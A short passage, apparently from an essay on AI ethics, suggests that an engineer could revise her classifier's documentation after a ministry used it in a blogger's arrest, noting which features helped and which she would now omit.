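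Authors write these statements before publication, but the engineer can revise her classifier's documentation after the blogger's arrest. She could describe what the ministry did, which features helped it and which of them she would now leave out. The ministry would ignore the new text, but another engineer might read it before deciding whether to release a classifier with a replaceable policy.
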